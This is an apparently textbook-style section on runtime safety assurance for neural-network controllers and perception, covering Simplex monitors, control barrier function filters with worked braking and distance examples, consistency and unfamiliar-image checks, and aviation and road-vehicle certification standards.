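A Simplex architecture consists of the network, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between the two. For the braking car, the backup can apply full braking, and the monitor can use the control envelope described earlier. The monitor lets the network's command through only if the car will still have room to stop after the step (v²/12 metres at speed v). Otherwise the backup takes over.

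The monitor also has to allow for its own delay. At 20 metres per second, a monitor that took half a second longer to react would have to switch 10 metres earlier.

Teuber and colleagues prove in advance that a network obeys such a rule. A Simplex monitor instead enforces the rule at run time, so nobody has to analyse the network, and the safety argument covers only the monitor, the backup and the brakes.

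The backup has to be safe whenever the monitor switches to it. A car or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in the air cannot. Another potential problem, raised in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), is that the monitors and the backup may be no easier to verify than the network.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter can also adjust the network's command instead of replacing the whole controller. The usual method relies on a control barrier function h, which gives every state a number that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows only commands for which

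    rate of change of h ≥ -α h

Here α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. A plant that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

Suppose a car has to stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, and the controller sets its speed u directly. The distance d is then the only state variable. With h = d - 2, h changes at the rate -u, and α = 0.5 per second gives

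    -u ≥ -0.5 (d - 2),   so   u ≤ 0.5 (d - 2)

The car may drive at up to 5 metres per second when it is 12 metres away and up to 2 metres per second when it is 6 metres away, and it must be stopped at 2 metres. At 6 metres, the filter reduces a network command of 4 metres per second to 2 and leaves a command of 1.5 unchanged. For plants with several commands, a program searches for the permitted combination closest to the network's output. This optimization problem is small enough to solve at every step.

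A real car cannot change its speed instantly. When it drives at this limit, its deceleration is half its speed, or 2.5 metres per second squared at 5 metres per second. A car that can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared can therefore follow the limit only up to 12 metres per second. At higher speeds, h must also depend on speed. With h = d - 2 - v²/12, full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has at least one command available. Finding such a function is the difficult part of the method, and it gets harder with more state variables.

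### A margin for perception error

If the estimated distance is 1 metre too long, the filter lets the car approach until the estimate is 2 metres and the true distance is 1. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin that grows with ε, the largest possible error of the estimate. In the example, the limit becomes

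    u ≤ 0.5 (d̂ - 2 - ε)

With ε = 1 and an estimate of 6 metres, the car may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second instead of 2. That is the correct limit for 5 metres, the shortest true distance the estimate allows. In many plants, the effect of a command depends on the state. The margin then also grows with the size of the command, because a strong command can do more harm when the estimate is wrong.

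If ε is too large, no command may satisfy the stricter condition. Dean and her co-authors therefore calculate the largest tolerable error for each state and use it to determine how many training images engineers need near that state. States with little tolerance need more images. Engineers often allow small violations of the condition, at a penalty, so that the program always finds a command, but this loses the strict guarantee.

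The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled robot. A fixed virtual camera took 15 images of the robot a second, and a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and tilt, using kernel regression rather than a CNN. From the same starting state, an ordinary filter let the robot leave its safe set, while the new filter, which assumed an error of at most ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that analyses of machine learning usually concern the average error, whereas this guarantee needs a bound for every state.

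### When the estimate itself is wrong

No reasonable margin covers a very large estimation error. If the obstacle is 6 metres away and the network estimates 26 metres, the filter with ε = 1 permits 11.5 metres per second. The controller uses the same wrong estimate, so it will probably request a high speed, and the filter will allow it. An end-to-end controller produces no estimate, so its filter needs another source for the state.

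Independent sensors are the most direct remedy. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment company, built a Simplex-type system for the taxiing aircraft, with three ways to estimate its distance from the centre line without the network:

- The preferred monitor adds up velocity readings from GPS.
- A conventional vision program looks for the edges of the centre line. The system uses it when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS position.
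- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available. Its errors grow quickly: a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes 2 metres after 20 seconds.

A selector continually chooses the most reliable estimate, and a second component commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, based on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the braking distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated both components from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct.

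For a demonstration, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and was used to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and was used to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs without a failure rate, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

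The vision monitor uses different software from the network but still needs a camera image, so fog or a dirty lens could disable both. GPS and inertial sensors avoid this problem. They can't always locate the aircraft precisely enough to replace the camera for steering, but a monitor needs less precision because it only has to detect that the aircraft is getting too close to the edge.

### Checking one image against known geometry

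Even without a second sensor, a system can check whether the network's outputs are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. A CNN finds the four corners of a runway in an image and gives an uncertainty for each coordinate. A program estimates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners. It then uses that estimate to project the real runway's corners into the image and compares them with the network's. If the differences are too large for the stated uncertainties, the system rejects the estimate.

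In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could produce such a view of a runway with the known dimensions, so the check detected the error. The researchers introduced the same error throughout their validation set of 1,261 images, and the check clearly separated the altered cases from the originals. The CNNs ran at 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop, with average errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels.

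The check can miss errors that are consistent with one another. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation take up six numbers, which leaves only two to reveal an inconsistency. If the network shifts all four corners in a way that matches the view from another position, the check passes even though the estimated position is wrong. Valentin and colleagues note that the check becomes less effective as the corners' errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. They also warn that a network can produce badly wrong predictions with high confidence on images unlike its training data, so they do not rely on its uncertainty estimates alone.

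### Unfamiliar images and predicted safety

A detector of unfamiliar images compares each new image with the training data. Many detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The conformal method described earlier can turn the reconstruction error into a probability. If engineers have set aside 999 familiar images, a new image from the same source has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a larger error than any of them.

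Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes detectors of this kind and their evaluation on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle. Cofer's system also checks whether the images resemble the training data, and uses the result to decide when an aircraft that has slowed or stopped may resume taxiing.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms in a control loop. If a camera takes ten images a second and the detector rejects one familiar image in 1,000, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Combining several images reduces false alarms but delays the reaction. The detector can also miss the network's errors in ordinary scenes. The side marking that the taxi network mistook for the centre line would look normal among images from that runway.

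Engineers can also train a monitor to predict the chance that the machine will stay safe over the next few seconds. They simulate many runs, record what the monitor would have observed, and train it to predict which runs break the safety constraint. The machine slows down or stops when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a limit.

Such predictions should be calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the runs given a 90 per cent chance of staying safe do stay safe. But if half of all runs are safe, a monitor that always predicts 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated yet useless for deciding when to stop. Calibration may also fail in conditions that nobody simulated.

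### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Mitra and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot check a perception contract directly, because the contract depends on the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore uses the contract in reverse. For each estimate, a program finds all the true states that could have produced it and gives the riskiest to the controller. If the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, and the true distance could be from 14 to 23 metres, the controller acts as if it were 14.

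Choosing an action for the riskiest possible state preserves safety only if that action is also safe in all the other possible states. That is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, since braking hard enough for a 14-metre gap is also enough for a 23-metre one. It is less straightforward for lane position, because if the car could be near either edge, a sharp turn away from one takes it towards the other.

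The researchers built the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates recorded during three hours of simulated driving. They tested it on adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the YOLO and LaneNet networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the original nine safe. In the 33 corrected scenarios, the car took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception.

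The other 12 scenarios remained unsafe. According to the logs, the true state had fallen outside the set the program calculated. On new data, the set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases. The correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, in 12 with another and in only 6 with the third. All three controllers used the same networks and the same contract, so the results probably differed because some controllers took the car into states where the contract was less accurate.

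### Some collisions are worse than others

An ordinary barrier function treats a cardboard box and a person carrying boiling water alike if they occupy the same space. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, replace this either-or view of safety with a continuous risk score for a mobile robot. The robot combines a camera with lidar and estimates four kinds of risk for each object or person: from motion, from height (a heavy object that could fall, or a hole the robot could fall into), from sharp edges and from heat. For each kind, the program multiplies the severity by a score for how likely the object is to affect the robot's planned route. It then combines the results:

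    risk = 1 - (1 - r₁)(1 - r₂)(1 - r₃)(1 - r₄)

Values of 0.3 for motion, 0.2 for sharpness and zero for the other two give a total risk of 1 - 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the program has no usable evidence about one of the four, it assumes 0.25 instead of zero. The safety filter pushes the robot's path further from the object when the total is higher. It also uses a barrier condition, which limits how much of the remaining safety margin the robot may use in each step.

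In simulation, the robot made a wider detour around a person with a steaming pot than it did with a filter that considered only the person. It also avoided a shallow hole that it drove into with the older filter, although the researchers had to tilt the lidar down by 17 degrees to detect the hole. But the average risk score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463 when the robot passed an obstacle at 0.8 instead of 0.2 metres per second, even though a collision at the higher speed would have had 16 times as much energy.

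Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a real robot. To detect steam in the simulator, they compared each image with one of the same scene without steam, which a robot in a real restaurant would not have. The program also estimates an object's weight from its appearance and size, so it could easily mistake a full container for an empty one. Lidar gives the filter distances that do not depend on the camera, but the risk scores still rely heavily on image networks with no proven limit on their errors.

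### What aviation regulators accept

The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Engineers normally do this by tracing the code back to the requirements, but they can't do that with a network's weights. Regulators are therefore developing rules for how engineers collect data, train a network, test it and monitor it in use.

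The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Developers have to control how they select and label the data, and show that the data represent that domain. Their tests should cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. After the system enters service, somebody has to monitor it for declining performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour.

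EASA also distinguishes four levels of autonomy:

| Level | Role of the AI system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A network that steers a taxiing aircraft would probably count as Level 2 if a pilot supervises it, and would be Level 3 if not. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers Levels 1 and 2. A proposed new issue, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), would add Level 3 and reinforcement learning. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications as a step towards formal rules. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover only Levels 1 and 2, and a planned second proposal would apply them to individual areas of aviation. None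 of these texts is binding yet.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not specified which tools developers should use to meet the objectives for the operational design domain. Covering that domain is difficult because it contains so many combinations of conditions. If engineers divide each of ten conditions, such as cloud cover and time of day, into five ranges, there are almost ten million combinations. Researchers are adapting their own tools to meet the objectives. For example, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann extended a statistical analysis tool to support EASA's objectives for a camera-based network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the centre line.

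SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft aviation standard for machine learning, covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. Aviation grades software from level A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, for those with no effect on safety. The draft allows machine learning only up to level C, which excludes the two most critical levels. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

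Under this limit, a network could not have sole responsibility for landing an airliner. But existing aviation practice allows a component to have a lower level if an independent component, developed to a stricter level, prevents its errors from causing an accident. A Simplex architecture can provide that protection. ASTM F3269-17, an American standard for unmanned aircraft, describes how monitors can keep a complex function within safe limits. Cofer reported in 2020 that the aim was to convince the US regulator that such monitors are sufficient, so that developers could update the network without recertifying the whole aircraft.

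### Standards for road vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. Developers who follow it define the conditions in which an AI component must work, derive safety requirements for the component and its data, and keep monitoring the component after release. They combine the evidence into a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document does not require a mathematical proof or set a maximum level of autonomy.

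It supplements older standards such as ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. According to the Dutch research organization TNO (2025), ISO 21448 and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, are insufficient for AI that learns from data. TNO also notes that an operational design domain is difficult to specify mathematically.

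Monitoring cars after they are sold is also at an early stage. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment during use as still conceptual, although software updates and worn sensors can change how a car behaves.
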